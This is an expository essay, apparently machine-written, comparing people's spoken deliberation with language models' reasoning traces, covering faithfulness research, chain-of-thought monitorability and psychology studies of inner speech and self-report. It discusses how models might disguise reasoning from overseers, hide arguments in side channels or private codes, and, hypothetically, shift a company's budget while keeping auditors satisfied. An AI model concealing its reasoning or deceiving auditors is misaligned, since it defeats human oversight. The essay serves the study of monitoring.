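# Human verbal deliberation and the reasoning traces of language models: how far stated reasons reveal and govern goals

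## What does it mean to compare a model's reasoning trace with a person's spoken deliberation?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before it answers or acts. It often reads like a person working through a problem aloud, setting out options, comparing them, sometimes doubling back, and arriving at a choice. For decades, psychologists have asked people to speak while solving a problem or to explain their choices afterwards. In both cases, a stated reason, the consideration a person gives for a choice, may have had no effect on the choice. Here, "motive" means the lasting aim or disposition that actually drives a person's choices, and "goal" means the same for a model.

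### How a model writes a trace and acts on it

A language model is a network of layers that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. A trace of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 passes, and each token comes from one pass and becomes input to all later ones. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as one step of internal calculation for every word of output.

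Later passes can also use the stored internal results of earlier ones, but only in higher layers. In a network of 60 layers, what layer 40 computes at one token can reach layer 41 at a later token, but it can return to layer 1 only by being output as a token and fed back in as text. A short series of steps needs no text, but Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series, with each step depending on the last, has to pass through the written trace at some point. They compare the trace to working memory, but grant that tokens could carry meanings people cannot decode and that other relevant reasoning could stay inside the layers.

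Training affects what the trace contains. When a user asks an ordinary chat model to reason step by step, the trace is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else the model writes. Developers train reasoning models differently. They reward a correct final answer and, in the basic recipe, do not grade the trace separately. Korbak and colleagues infer that such a trace may contain things that training penalises in the final output, including an intent to misbehave.

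An agent is a model running inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a request in a set format, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model continues from. In the shopping tests of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), the model was instructed to explain its reasons for choosing a product before selecting it, and was given a function that puts the product in the cart. The explanation and the function call are both strings of tokens from the same network. The model generates the call with the explanation in its context, but nothing in the set-up guarantees that the choice follows from the stated reasons.

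### Inner alignment and the hope of reading a goal

Developers choose what to reward, but they do not write a goal into the network. Suppose they reward a purchasing agent for buying good paper cheaply, and the best supplier was usually listed first during training. A system that aims at low cost and a system that picks whatever is listed first would earn nearly the same reward, and the difference would become obvious only if someone reordered the list. Inner alignment is the match between the goal a trained system actually pursues and the goal its developers trained it for. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, presented options in both orders and found that some models chose whichever came first in 88 to 100% of bookings. The cause is unknown, and a fixed habit of this kind may be too crude to count as a goal.

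Using the word goal need not commit anyone to a view about machine minds. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, allows that even a thermostat has goals in a thin sense. He separates attitudes that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. A trace written this minute might express an active aim and leave a standing one unmentioned. (Where goals sit is a dispute of its own, for a later section.)

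In August 2022, Tamera Lanham's *Externalized reasoning oversight* proposed checking a model's inner alignment by having it think out loud and overseeing the reasoning it writes. If planning happens in readable text, a reader can find the goal in the plan before the agent acts on it. The proposal requires tests of whether written reasoning is authentic, meaning that reasoning people would disapprove of could not go undetected. It also requires models that pass those tests and a way to oversee the reasoning, either by blocking an output when its trace looks bad or by training the model to reason acceptably. Lanham warned that such training could teach a model to disguise its reasoning, and suggested that a network with fewer layers might depend more on the written text, since it could do less in a single pass.

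Lanham's July 2023 follow-up post, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, reported on two papers from the AI company Anthropic, which found that models sometimes ignored their written reasoning, depending on the task and the size of the model. Even a complete and honest trace can fail to reveal that an agent's actions will cause harm. For example, an agent may order from a supplier that poisons a river without the river ever figuring in its plan, and its trace would then contain no harmful aim.

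### Revealing a goal and governing an act

Lanham's hope combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that the words reveal the goal. This requires faithfulness, the degree to which a stated account matches the process that produced the answer or act. The second is that the words govern the act. This requires causal dependence, meaning that the act would have been different if the reasoning text had been different.

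*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) gives causal dependence a formal definition for the steps of a trace. Let $M$ be the model, $q$ the question, $R$ the reasoning steps written so far, and $R \setminus c$ the same steps with step $c$ taken out. Step $c$ is a cause of the step that the model writes next when

$$M(q, R) \not\approx M(q, R \setminus c)$$

The left side is what the model writes next given the full text, and the right side is what it writes with step $c$ deleted. If the two differ in content, the later step depends on step $c$. The same comparison works when the model's next output is an action. The formula does not measure whether step $c$ is true or why the model wrote it.

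A stated reason can reveal an agent's goal without affecting what the agent does, and it can also govern the action while misleading readers about the goal. Suppose an agent has quotes for printer paper from three suppliers, and its trace reads "B is cheapest, so order from B." If the agent does aim at low cost and would have ordered from B without a trace, the trace reveals its goal but has no effect on the order. Suppose instead that the agent leans towards supplier names that were common in its training text, and that this leads it to write a sentence about B's excellent delivery record. If it would have ordered from C without that sentence, the sentence governs the order, but a reader who takes it at face value learns the wrong goal. Both cases occur in people too. A man who mutters "I'm starving" on his way to the fridge would have gone there anyway. A woman who tells herself that she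 runs for her health may need to say so to get out of the door, even though her real aim is to beat her sister's time.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) provides some evidence of this separation in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. It scored traces on how well their concepts aligned with the network's internal features and on how strongly they affected the answer. On easy science questions, 52% of traces with high alignment had a large effect, against 48% of traces with low alignment. On mathematical word problems, the figures were 56% and 44%. The correlations between the two scores were 0.04 and 0.12, so on these tasks one score barely predicted the other. However, concept alignment is only a rough stand-in for revealing a goal, and a model this small may be a poor guide to large ones.

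Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that a model can complete only by writing out its reasoning from tasks where it merely tends to write it out. This distinction is especially relevant to whether stated reasons govern what a model does, because the written reasoning is guaranteed to contribute to the result only when the model needs it. A model can probably choose among three price quotes for paper without writing out any reasoning.

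### Four causal structures

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, drew two small diagrams that are a useful place to start. With "trace" for his "CoT", they are:

- Question → trace → answer
- Trace ← "actual reasoning" → answer

He complained that research on faithfulness mostly checks whether the answer is a function of the trace alone. An accurate trace may fail this check because the reasoning it transcribes also determined the answer directly. The check can also miss a misleading trace, such as one that openly gives ground B for answer A but contains a concealed argument for A on ground C. He also doubted that anyone should expect models to pass, since people's explanations leave factors out too, partly because people aren't conscious of some of them and partly because a full account would take an enormous number of words.

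There are four structures if we separate out the case where the choice comes before the reasons and the case where words have their effect through something other than their meaning. Suppose Nadia has offers from a hospital and a bank, and says "I'm taking the hospital job because the work matters to me." Suppose the purchasing agent writes "B has the best delivery record, so order from B", and orders from B.

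In a *causal chain*, the words cause the act through what they mean. Nadia begins undecided, talks it over, and makes her choice because of the thought about meaningful work. If she had talked about her debts instead, she would have signed with the bank. The agent compares delivery records in its trace, then uses its written conclusion to fill in the supplier's name. If the trace had favoured C, the agent would have ordered from C.

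In a *common cause*, one hidden process produces both the words and the act. Nadia spent years looking after a sick parent, and that history leads her both to choose the hospital and to say the sentence. She would have taken the same job if she had said nothing. In the agent, the passes over the quotes internally determine which supplier delivers on time, and that result separately produces the sentence and the order. The stated reason is true in both cases.

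In a *prior decision*, the choice comes first and the words follow from it. Nadia made up her mind when she liked her interviewer, and thought of the point about meaningful work later. Her sentence is then a rationalization, a justification built for a conclusion reached on other grounds. If she sincerely believes it and doesn't know she made it up, it is also a confabulation. The agent leans towards B because B is first on the list, and its trace then collects points in B's favour. Something similar happens in real job searches. *Trying to choose which job you should take?* (Alsup, 2022) reports two studies by Brian Swider and Laurens Bujold Steed in which applicants' early favourites influenced both how they interpreted information about their offers and which offer they took. This is not a pure prior decision, because applicants' deliberation may still have contributed to the choice if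 the early favourite worked partly by changing how they interpreted later information.

In a *side channel*, the words cause the act, but by a route other than their plain meaning. Nadia announces her reason to her family, then sticks with the hospital because backing out would be embarrassing. She would have done the same if she had announced any other reason as firmly. The agent's trace mentions B six times and C once, and the repetition makes "B" more likely to appear in the order, whatever the sentences assert. Nostalgebraist's concealed argument is a more worrying example of a side channel.

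### What would tell the structures apart

Two interventions would separate the pure cases: changing the words while keeping the situation the same, and shifting the choice before any words appear.

| Structure | Change the words | Shift the choice before the words |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | A new meaning changes the act; a paraphrase does not | No choice exists yet to shift |
| Common cause | The act stays the same | The act changes; the old reasons remain |
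| Prior decision | The act stays the same | The act changes, and new reasons appear to fit it |
| Side channel | Wording, repetition or audience changes the act, even with the meaning held constant | No choice exists yet to shift |

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested whether ordinary chat models' answers depend on their reasoning steps, and Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the work to reasoning models. They replaced the steps with corrupted ones and measured the drop in accuracy. Separately, they kept the steps and put a wrong hint in the instruction. On three-digit multiplication, corrupted steps cut GPT-4's accuracy from 0.816 to 0.040, and the hint did not reduce it. On nine-digit addition, corrupted steps barely changed its accuracy (0.998 to 0.994), but the hint reduced it to 0.826. GPT-4's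 multiplication results therefore fitted a causal chain, in which the instruction affects the answer only through the steps, while its addition results fitted what Bao and colleagues call explaining rather than reasoning. The causal chain fitted 30% of the pairings of model and task across five ordinary models and 63% across five reasoning models.

These shares come from about thirty pairings in each group, all on mathematics or logic problems, which have right and wrong answers, unlike the choice of an employer. A fall in accuracy also shows only that the answer depended on the words, not whether they acted as a causal chain or a side channel. Steady accuracy doesn't distinguish a common cause from a prior decision. Bao and colleagues took the causal chain as the human standard, citing research on how rational people solve complex problems. Judging by Swider and Steed's applicants, people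 choosing a job fall short of that standard.

Shifting a model's choice before it reasons requires access to its internal activity. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that researchers could read the final answer from this activity before the trace began, and could change the answer by steering the activity. Some of the traces that followed contained false premises that led to the new answer, which fits a prior decision. Others kept true premises from which the answer did not follow, which looks more like a common cause behind both the trace and the answer. On the paper's interpretation, the activity seems to represent task-relevant concepts that are enough to determine the answer, rather than a separate record of the answer. In a network, as in Nadia, it may be hard to distinguish a choice already made from the materials from which a choice will follow.

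Nobody can edit a person's speech mid-sentence the way researchers can edit a model's trace, and nostalgebraist used this difference to question what such edits show. If a machine took control of your voice, made you argue that Parisians speak Italian, and then let you give the final answer yourself, saying "French" would hardly prove that you hide your reasons.

A less intrusive test varies part of the situation and leaves the stated reasoning unedited. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) kept each item's title and content fixed, changed the displayed source, and found that agents' selections changed. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, list position still affected purchases even with a prompt instructing the agent to ignore it. Such results identify a factor that influenced the choice, but researchers have to read the traces separately to see whether the stated reasons include it.

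### Which kind of human talk a trace resembles

People put their choices into words on different occasions, some of which provide better evidence than others. Inner speech is silent talk to oneself, as when Nadia goes over the two offers on the bus. A concurrent report is what she says while she compares them, for instance when a researcher has asked her to think aloud. A retrospective report is what she tells a friend months later, when memory and self-image can shape her account. *Positive Illusions* (2005) followed graduating students through two year-long studies of job search, and the students believed their preferences had been more consistent than those they had expressed along the way. A public justification is written or spoken for people who will judge it, like the letter in which Nadia turns down the bank.

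A reasoning trace has the timing of a concurrent report because the model produces it while reasoning. Chalmers compares it to thinking out loud, where spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. He reserves the comparison with inner speech for systems that use intermediate steps without outputting them. He adds that traces are often unfaithful and very likely incomplete. For a reasoning model whose developers do not grade the trace, the closest match seems to be thinking aloud with little regard for an audience. This comparison fits much less well when a prompt asks an ordinary model to explain itself, as in the shopping tests. The model writes that explanation before it acts, but it is responding to a request for reasons, and in that respect the explanation is closer to public justification.

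A model's account of itself after the fact is yet another kind of evidence. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of how it wrote the poem. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. They judged that Gemini's description imitated the way human writers describe their work.

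The label "thinking aloud" can mislead. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) takes the term from psychology and applies it to short remarks that a voice assistant makes to fill the silence while a separate reasoning trace runs in the background. Those remarks update the listener on progress, and their designers did not intend them to reveal the reasoning.

Thinking aloud is the closest human match to a reasoning trace, but the two differ in how a wrong word can affect what follows. When Nadia thinks aloud, she can say the wrong word, notice, and carry on with the thought she had. The program running a model usually picks each token partly at random, and every later pass takes that token as input along with the rest of the text. A later pass may correct a badly chosen word, but the model may also use it as a premise in its later reasoning.

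## Do people and language models do their thinking in words?

When Nadia says the wrong word but carries on with her thought, the thought seems not to have depended on that word. If people often reason without words, it would be unsurprising for a model to do some of its reasoning outside the trace. Whether it can do so depends on how the network is built and what it has learned.

### How talk becomes inner speech

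In the 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky traced inner speech back to conversation. For example, a father helping his daughter with a jigsaw might tell her to look for the edge pieces first. Later, doing a jigsaw alone, she says "edges first" aloud to herself, which psychologists call private speech. As she grows, she says it more briefly and quietly, until she only thinks it. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) summarises this as the child building an internal model of the helper and using it to guide herself when the helper is absent.

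Jean Piaget, who studied private speech first, took it instead as a sign that young children cannot adopt another person's point of view, according to *Private speech* (2026), a comparison of a language model with children. John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, thought that inner speech was ordinary speech that had gradually become silent. Vygotsky believed that the language itself changed as it became internal. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015), a review of the field, reports that he expected grammar to shrink to something like notes, because the thinker already knows the topic. He also expected words to gain private associations, so that "interview" might stand for an appointment, the dread of it and the hope of a better job. In Fernyhough's theory, this condensed form is the default, and it expands into full inner dialogue under stress or when a problem is hard.

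Later research supports much of this. Most studies find private speech in almost all children, and its use is related to how hard a task is and how well the child does. But adults keep using it, and children also talk to themselves to pretend and to practise for social encounters. On Vygotsky's account, children can already solve some problems before they learn to speak, and language changes how they solve them. A stranger would probably learn little from a written copy of someone's condensed inner speech.

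### How often adults talk to themselves

People report much more inner speech on questionnaires than when they are asked about particular moments. In *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* (Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues, 2019), 260 psychology students estimated that they were talking to themselves 68% of the time on average. Russell Hurlburt, a co-author of that paper, developed a method called descriptive experience sampling. A beeper goes off at random moments, participants note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and interviewers go through the notes with them, typically within 24 hours. *The phenomena of inner experience* (Heavey and Hurlburt, 2008) used this method with 30 students, who each described ten moments. Heavey and colleagues later reported that inner speech occurred in 28% of those moments. The other common experiences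 were mental images, feelings, attention to a sensation, and unsymbolized thinking, which is Hurlburt's term for thinking without words, images or other symbols.

Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024), in *Comparing incomparables*, object that the sampling method relies on participants' memories and interviewers' interpretations, and uses very small samples. They also argue that random beeps will underestimate how much people talk to themselves, because people do so in response to particular events. This last objection seems weak, because random moments are the right sample for measuring how much of the time people do something. Their criticism of the questionnaire, which asked students what portion of their experience each of five kinds made up, is stronger, because the average answers add up to about 282%. A person can picture a scene and feel sad at once, so the portions can overlap, but a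 total that high suggests that the students were not estimating shares of time at all. The 28% is a rough figure too, but even if the true share were double, a large part of waking experience would have no words in it.

People also differ widely in how much inner speech they report. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) compared 47 people who reported a lot of inner speech with 46 who reported little on four tasks. The second group recalled fewer words in the right order from lists of five (3.69 against 4.19 on the ordinary lists). They were also worse at judging from pictures whether the names of two objects rhymed (84% correct against 92% for names with matching spelling, such as "sock" and "clock"). Both gaps disappeared among participants who said they had talked aloud during the task, although the study had limited power to detect such an effect.

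The groups did equally well at alternating between adding 3 and subtracting 3, even when nothing on screen showed which came next. Both groups also took longer to tell two cats apart than to tell a cat from a dog, an effect some researchers attribute to the two cats sharing the word "cat".

Rhyme and word-list tasks are about words, so trouble with them is weak evidence about thinking in general. The alternating task is more informative. In earlier experiments, people did worse at this kind of unprompted switching when they had to say something irrelevant at the same time. So people who use inner speech to switch do worse without it, but people who rarely use it seem to switch just as well by other means.

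Nedergaard and Lupyan coined the word anendophasia for a complete lack of inner speech. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts that people who report little inner speech performed differently from people who report a lot, but finds no compelling evidence that anyone lacks it altogether. Comparing these two groups could hardly settle whether anyone does.

### Reasoning after severe loss of language

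Beepers and questionnaires record only the thinking that people notice, so studying people with brain damage is a stronger test. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, 2024) draws on evidence from people with global aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to produce and understand language, often after a large stroke. Some of them can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, and work out what another person believes. Brain scans of healthy people also suggest that some thinking doesn't need language, because the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little while people do sums or solve puzzles.

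This is strong evidence against the view that language is the only medium of thought. If people reasoned by building sentences, someone who could no longer build or understand one should be unable to reason. The evidence is weaker against more modest views, several of which Colas and colleagues had set out two years earlier. Daniel Dennett held that learning a language reorganises the brain, rather like installing a program that works step by step on hardware that does many things at once. Studying adults with aphasia cannot test this claim, because they had decades of language before their strokes. Others, such as Peter Carruthers, hold that language carries only some thoughts. Andy Clark argued that language does not change how the brain computes but turns problems the brain could not otherwise solve into ones it can. A patient who solves a non-verbal puzzle may still fail at the problems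 that Clark thinks require words.

There is good evidence that words help people think even when they could think without them. *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) reviews experiments in which students who explained material to themselves learned it better, especially when later problems went beyond what they had studied. Explaining also corrects mistakes. For example, people overestimate how well they understand a zipper until they try to explain how it works.

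### What has to pass through the tokens

A language model of the usual design has less freedom than a person to think silently for longer, because its results can return to the first layer only as tokens. In a network of 60 layers, the longest chain of calculation before the model writes anything, with each layer using the result of the one below, is 60 layers long. A longer question gives the network more positions to work on side by side, but the chain still ends at layer 60. Once the model writes a token, that token enters at layer 1 and the climb begins again. For a network of $L$ layers and a trace of $T$ tokens, the longest possible chain up to the first token of the answer is

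$$L \times (T + 1)$$

With 60 layers and 500 tokens, that comes to 30,060 layers instead of 60.

Sixty layers can do more than sixty everyday steps, because many tasks that look long don't need a long chain of steps. Adding 1,000 numbers one at a time takes 999 additions in a row. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs until one number is left, takes ten rounds, and a network can do all the additions within a round at the same time. But there is no known general shortcut for following a computer program in which each instruction depends on the result of the last.

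William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analysed how a trace changes what transformers, the standard design for language models, can compute. In their idealised version, a transformer without a trace can solve only problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$, roughly those that a circuit can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows. A trace whose length grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds little. If the trace can grow as a polynomial in the input's length, the transformer can solve every problem in $\mathsf{P}$, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that $\mathsf{P}$ is larger than $\mathsf{TC}^0$, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also establishes only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and the proof does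 not require the tokens to read as English.

The way back to layer 1 is also narrow. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

At one position in one layer, a large network might hold 8,000 values of 16 bits each, or 128,000 bits in total, more than 7,000 times as many as the token carries. The network presumably doesn't use all of that capacity, and later passes can still read these values in their higher layers. But anything fed back into the bottom layer has to fit into about 17 bits per token. That is enough for a digit carried over in a sum, which needs fewer than four bits, but not for the exact look of a face.

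Extra tokens can help a model even when they are meaningless. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to produce a row of dots before answering. With the dots, the models solved two artificial tasks that they could not reliably solve when they had to answer immediately. One task was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. A network can check each set of three separately, and the dots give it more positions to do this. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Merrill said, "There's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

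Dots let a network do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. The next token is a dot whatever the network has computed, so it carries no results back to layer 1. The small models also needed training data designed to teach them to use the dots. Larger models may now learn this without such training. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, reported similar gains in recent commercial models that answered without a reasoning trace.

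### Needing a trace and tending to write one

The argument from depth applies only to tasks too long for a single pass. On shorter tasks, a model may write a trace simply because training has made it likely to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this tendency from a need to write a trace. The need remains as long as the network's design and abilities stay the same, but further training could remove the tendency without making the model worse at the task.

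We can't work out from theory alone which tasks a model needs a trace for. In tests by Bao and colleagues, corrupting the steps ruined GPT-4's three-digit multiplication but barely affected its nine-digit addition. In principle, a network of modest depth could do either in one pass, but GPT-4 had apparently learned to do only the addition inside its layers. A newer model may have learned to do both, so the results of such a test on one model can be wrong for the next.

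Traces can also help a model connect facts that its training texts never connected directly, which is a separate benefit from depth. A model may have seen many texts that connect a town with its river and many that connect the river with the sea it flows into, but none that connect the town with the sea. It has to guess if asked directly about the town and the sea, but if it writes down the river first, its training has covered each step. Lombrozo reports mathematical and experimental support for this explanation, and notes that the system it describes predicts the next word and may only imitate human reasoning.

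Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is more skeptical. His laboratory replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. He told Quanta Magazine that a trace works like mumbling to jog your memory, where almost any related words will do. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would. Neither description fits every task. Irrelevant text cannot replace an intermediate result that the model needs and can return to its first layer only through the trace. On tasks without such a result, Kambhampati may well be right.

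### When verbal thinking makes performance worse

If traces were just a readable copy of what a network does anyway, writing one should never make its answers much worse. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for cases where it does. They chose six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they think in words, and had models do much larger versions of them with and without writing a trace. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can answer directly or write a trace first, on all six.

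| Task | GPT-4o without a trace | GPT-4o with a trace | Reason that Liu and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a hidden letter pattern | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct | People and models both learn such patterns better without describing them |
| Recognising a face | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct | Language is poor at recording fine visual detail |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | 2.9 rounds to learn | 12.5 rounds to learn | Explaining favours broad rules |
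| Spotting a logical inconsistency | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct | Models have seen far more formal logic than the human participants |
| Judging the tilt of a cup | 38% correct | 40% correct | Models lack the motor experience that people draw on |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | 80% correct | 87% correct | Models can look back at every fact |

(The inconsistency figures are for one of three sets of sentences, and the apartment figures are for the choices with the clearest winner.)

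In the letter-pattern task, each model saw 15 strings built from hidden rules and had to say whether a new string followed the same rules. People can learn to do this without being able to state the rules, and in some studies, though not all, they do worse when told to look for rules they can put into words. Most of the models did worse with a reasoning trace, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. The largest gap, 36 percentage points, was between the reasoning model o1-preview and GPT-4o answering directly. This comparison used two different models because nobody outside OpenAI could switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so GPT-4o's own drop of 23 points is the better measure of how much a trace lowers accuracy.

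The face task tests for verbal overshadowing, in which describing a thing in words makes it harder to recognise later. In Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler's classic 1990 experiment, people who had described a face were worse at picking it out afterwards. The effect does not occur with things that are easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement. The models had to find the same person among five candidates who all fit the same description, including age group, eye colour and hair type. All six models scored lower with a trace, but one drop was small enough to be chance, and two models did worse than guessing with or without one.

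In the task with exceptions, the models learned labels for lists of ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified each vehicle, so a learner could look for a rule or memorise the plates. People asked to explain the labels tend to look for a rule, and GPT-4o apparently did the same when it wrote a trace. After 15 rounds it was still labelling about eight out of ten correctly. This handicap disappeared when a prompt firmly told it to match licence plates. The trace therefore hurt its performance because of the strategy it led to, and a different trace could have avoided the problem.

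On the other three tasks, traces did not consistently hurt models the way deliberation hurts people. People who have to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at seeing the contradiction. Traces helped GPT-4o a great deal on this task, but they made Claude 3 Opus somewhat worse on all three sets of sentences. They also made Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model without a trace, somewhat worse on two of the sets. On the cup task, people do better by imagining the movement than by reasoning about it in words, but traces changed no model's score by more than chance. In the apartment study, people saw 48 facts for four seconds each and made worse choices after deliberating than after being distracted. The models had all the facts available as text, and traces mostly improved their choices, except for one Llama model that often failed to give an answer after writing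 a trace.

These explanations for the mismatches are plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test them separately, and they grant that their changes to the tasks might be responsible. Their broader claim, that human failures are a good guide to where traces hurt performance, has better support. They compared their 50 results with 378 from an earlier survey of traces. They then drew 50 results at random from that survey 100,000 times, and no draw had as large an average drop in performance as their own.

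The letter patterns reveal the most about where a model's thinking happens. GPT-4o recognised them far better when it answered without writing a trace, so whatever produced those better answers was not in a trace. Its answers got worse when it wrote one, which suggests that the worse answers depended on the writing. A reader who studied the trace might learn why the model went wrong, but not how it gets the right answer without writing.

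All of these models date from 2024, and the size of the penalty may have changed a lot since. Quanta Magazine reported that every researcher it spoke to accepted that failures on certain reasoning tasks, especially by smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest products. A newer model might avoid the licence-plate trap without a prompt. Faces will still be hard to describe in words, so some penalty could remain when a model relies on its own description instead of the picture.

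### Who needs words more?

On short tasks, neither people nor models seem to need words. People with severe aphasia can solve logic problems, and GPT-4o sorted strings of letters better when it answered directly, without first reasoning in writing. On long tasks that must go step by step, a model depends on its written tokens more than a person depends on speech. A brain constantly feeds its activity back into itself, so a person can hold an image in mind or follow a thought without words for minutes. An ordinary language model can pass results back to its first layer only by writing a token and reading it. It is like a person doing long division, who may not need to talk but won't get far without writing down the steps.

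The argument from depth shows that models depend on tokens, which need not be words in any useful sense. It would still hold if a model passed its intermediate results along in a private code, but not if the network were built to feed its internal state straight back to its first layer, a kind of design that Korbak and colleagues warn about.

Whether a language model needs words to pursue a goal depends mainly on how much working out the goal requires. A model acting as a purchasing agent can favour the first supplier on a list in a single pass, without writing the preference down. If it set out to move a company's whole budget to that supplier over a year while keeping the auditors satisfied, it would probably need a plan too long for one pass, and it would have to work out parts of the plan in tokens. But a simple preference, repeated with every order, could move much of the budget without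 any plan.

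## How accurately can people say why they made a choice?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) found by accident that an item's position can sway shoppers as well as purchasing agents. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, they describe a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one.

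When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no, often with a worried look. The researchers had tried to influence people with the smell of the garments, but this did not work. A companion study with four different nightgowns and 378 people found the same preference for items on the right. Nisbett and Wilson were not sure of the cause, but suggested that shoppers hold off on choosing the first things they see until they have looked around.

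### Three conclusions about stated reasons

Nisbett and Wilson drew three conclusions from their own experiments and a wide review of earlier work. First, people often cannot say accurately how a particular influence affected their judgment, and sometimes they don't know that the influence was there or that their judgment changed. Second, when people give reasons, they may be using beliefs they share with the people around them to work out what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than remembering how they decided. Third, when their reasons are correct, it is because those beliefs happen to fit the case, not because they observed what caused their choice.

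Some of the best support came from older experiments. In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and asked people to tie them together. Once they were stuck, he casually walked past and set one cord swinging. They typically took less than 45 seconds after that to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that Maier had found helped no one. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

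In a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, people changed their minds without noticing. High-school students who supported busing children to racially integrate schools discussed it with a student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against it. Most came to oppose busing. The researchers then asked the students what they had originally thought, and warned that they would check the answers against an earlier questionnaire. On average, the students remembered having opposed busing from the start.

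In their experiments, Nisbett and Wilson found that people overlooked real influences on their responses and reported influences that had no detectable effect. Students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" became more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight target words such as "Tide", memorising related pairs doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the pairs and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide". In another experiment, people watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating.

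The word-pair result is weaker than it looks. If 10% of students would have given the expected answer anyway, then memorising the pairs made no difference to about half of those who gave it afterwards. Some of them may have named Tide because their mothers buy it. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that something other than the influence they were studying may often have mattered more. They also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. This would be a serious bias, except that they turned out to be no better than the participants at predicting which influences would have an effect.

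### When people should get it right

Nisbett and Wilson thought people could sometimes explain their own responses correctly. For example, a man who has just been hit by a stranger can say why he dislikes the stranger. They predicted accurate reports when the real cause is easy to notice and remember, when it seems a plausible cause of the response, and when there are few other plausible causes. They expected more mistakes after a delay, or when the cause is something that failed to happen, such as a colleague not saying hello. They thought people would be especially likely to overlook the mechanics of judgment, such as the order in which they see things, because it seems absurd that a nightgown's place in a row could affect how good it seems.

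Some evidence about clinical psychologists and stockbrokers was awkward for Nisbett and Wilson's theory. Earlier studies had compared the weight these professionals said they gave to each fact with the weight their judgments implied. The two often differed considerably, but almost all the studies found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson replied that professionals learn in training how to weigh such facts, and may just be reciting those rules.

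To rule this out, they wanted researchers to add what they called causal theory controls. For example, a researcher could ask stockbrokers how much weight they give each factor before showing them any stocks, or ask what weights a colleague would use. They suspected that a stockbroker's guess about a colleague might predict his own judgments as accurately as his account of himself did.

### Could an outsider give the same reasons?

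Their comparison with outside observers tests for privileged access, meaning knowledge of your own mind that other people cannot get by watching you or guessing. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre and varied five things: whether the file said that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her.

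The readers judged four of the applicant's qualities and said how much each of the five things had affected each judgment. Working from short descriptions, observers who never saw the file answered similar questions, such as how much more they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

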